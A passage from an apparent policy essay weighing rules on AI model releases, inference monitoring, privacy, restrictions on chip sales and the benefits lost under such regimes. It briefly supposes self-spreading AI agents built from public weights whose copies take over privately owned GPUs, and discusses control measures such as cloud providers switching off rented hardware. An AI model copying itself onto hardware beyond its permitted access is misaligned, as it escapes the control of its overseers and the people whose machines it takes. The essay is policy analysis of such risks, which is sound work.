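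Finally, strict rules on new models make old ones more valuable. If developers aren't allowed to train or publish anything better, a criminal who wants a self-spreading agent will start from weights that are already public. The post-training limit and duties on inference could still apply to these weights, but are hard to enforce on private hardware. Barnett considers the release of a dangerous model almost impossible to reverse, whereas governments could recover from a failure of chip monitoring. This is a reason to start restricting new releases early, even though doing so doesn't affect models that are already public.

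### Privacy, home computers and lost benefits

Monitoring inference is much more intrusive than monitoring a data centre for forbidden training, which reveals little about ordinary people. Requests to a model can contain medical questions, business secrets or political opinions. Ansari notes that the law on such monitoring is less developed than the technology. Regulators could reduce the intrusion by requiring providers to keep account and usage records but not the text of conversations. Those records might show that an account suddenly rented fifty GPUs, but not what it used them for.

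Scher and colleagues also respond to the objection that their agreement would help authoritarian governments. They argue that a race to superintelligence would concentrate power far more, and that governments already inspect nuclear plants and control sensitive exports. This is a reasonable defense of inspecting a few thousand industrial sites, but it doesn't justify software that monitors what people run on their own computers. Scher and colleagues agree, and call monitoring consumer computers morally undesirable. They propose restricting research instead, so that these computers never become dangerous enough to need monitoring. If small models improve anyway, the draft has no acceptable rule for home computers.

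Restrictions on hardware sales would be less intrusive than monitoring. Barnett suggests that governments limit direct sales of AI chips to small buyers and encourage them to rent computing power from large data centres. This would leave fewer privately owned H100s for copies to take over, and cloud companies could switch off the rented ones. Extending the policy to gaming cards would affect millions of people who have no interest in AI, and the cards they already own would still work.

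The lost benefits depend on which rule a government chooses. The draft leaves existing models in use and allows exceptions for areas such as medicine and self-driving cars, so people would keep AI's current benefits but give up most future improvement. Barnett expects even this loss to become harder to accept as people depend more on AI and companies invest more on the assumption that progress will continue. For small models, the loss would include cheaper, more private tools that work offline. A rule that let small models improve at medicine or translation but not at hacking would preserve much of these benefits. However, developers would need a way to train general-purpose agents that are good at administering computers but bad at breaking into them, and the two skills overlap heavily.
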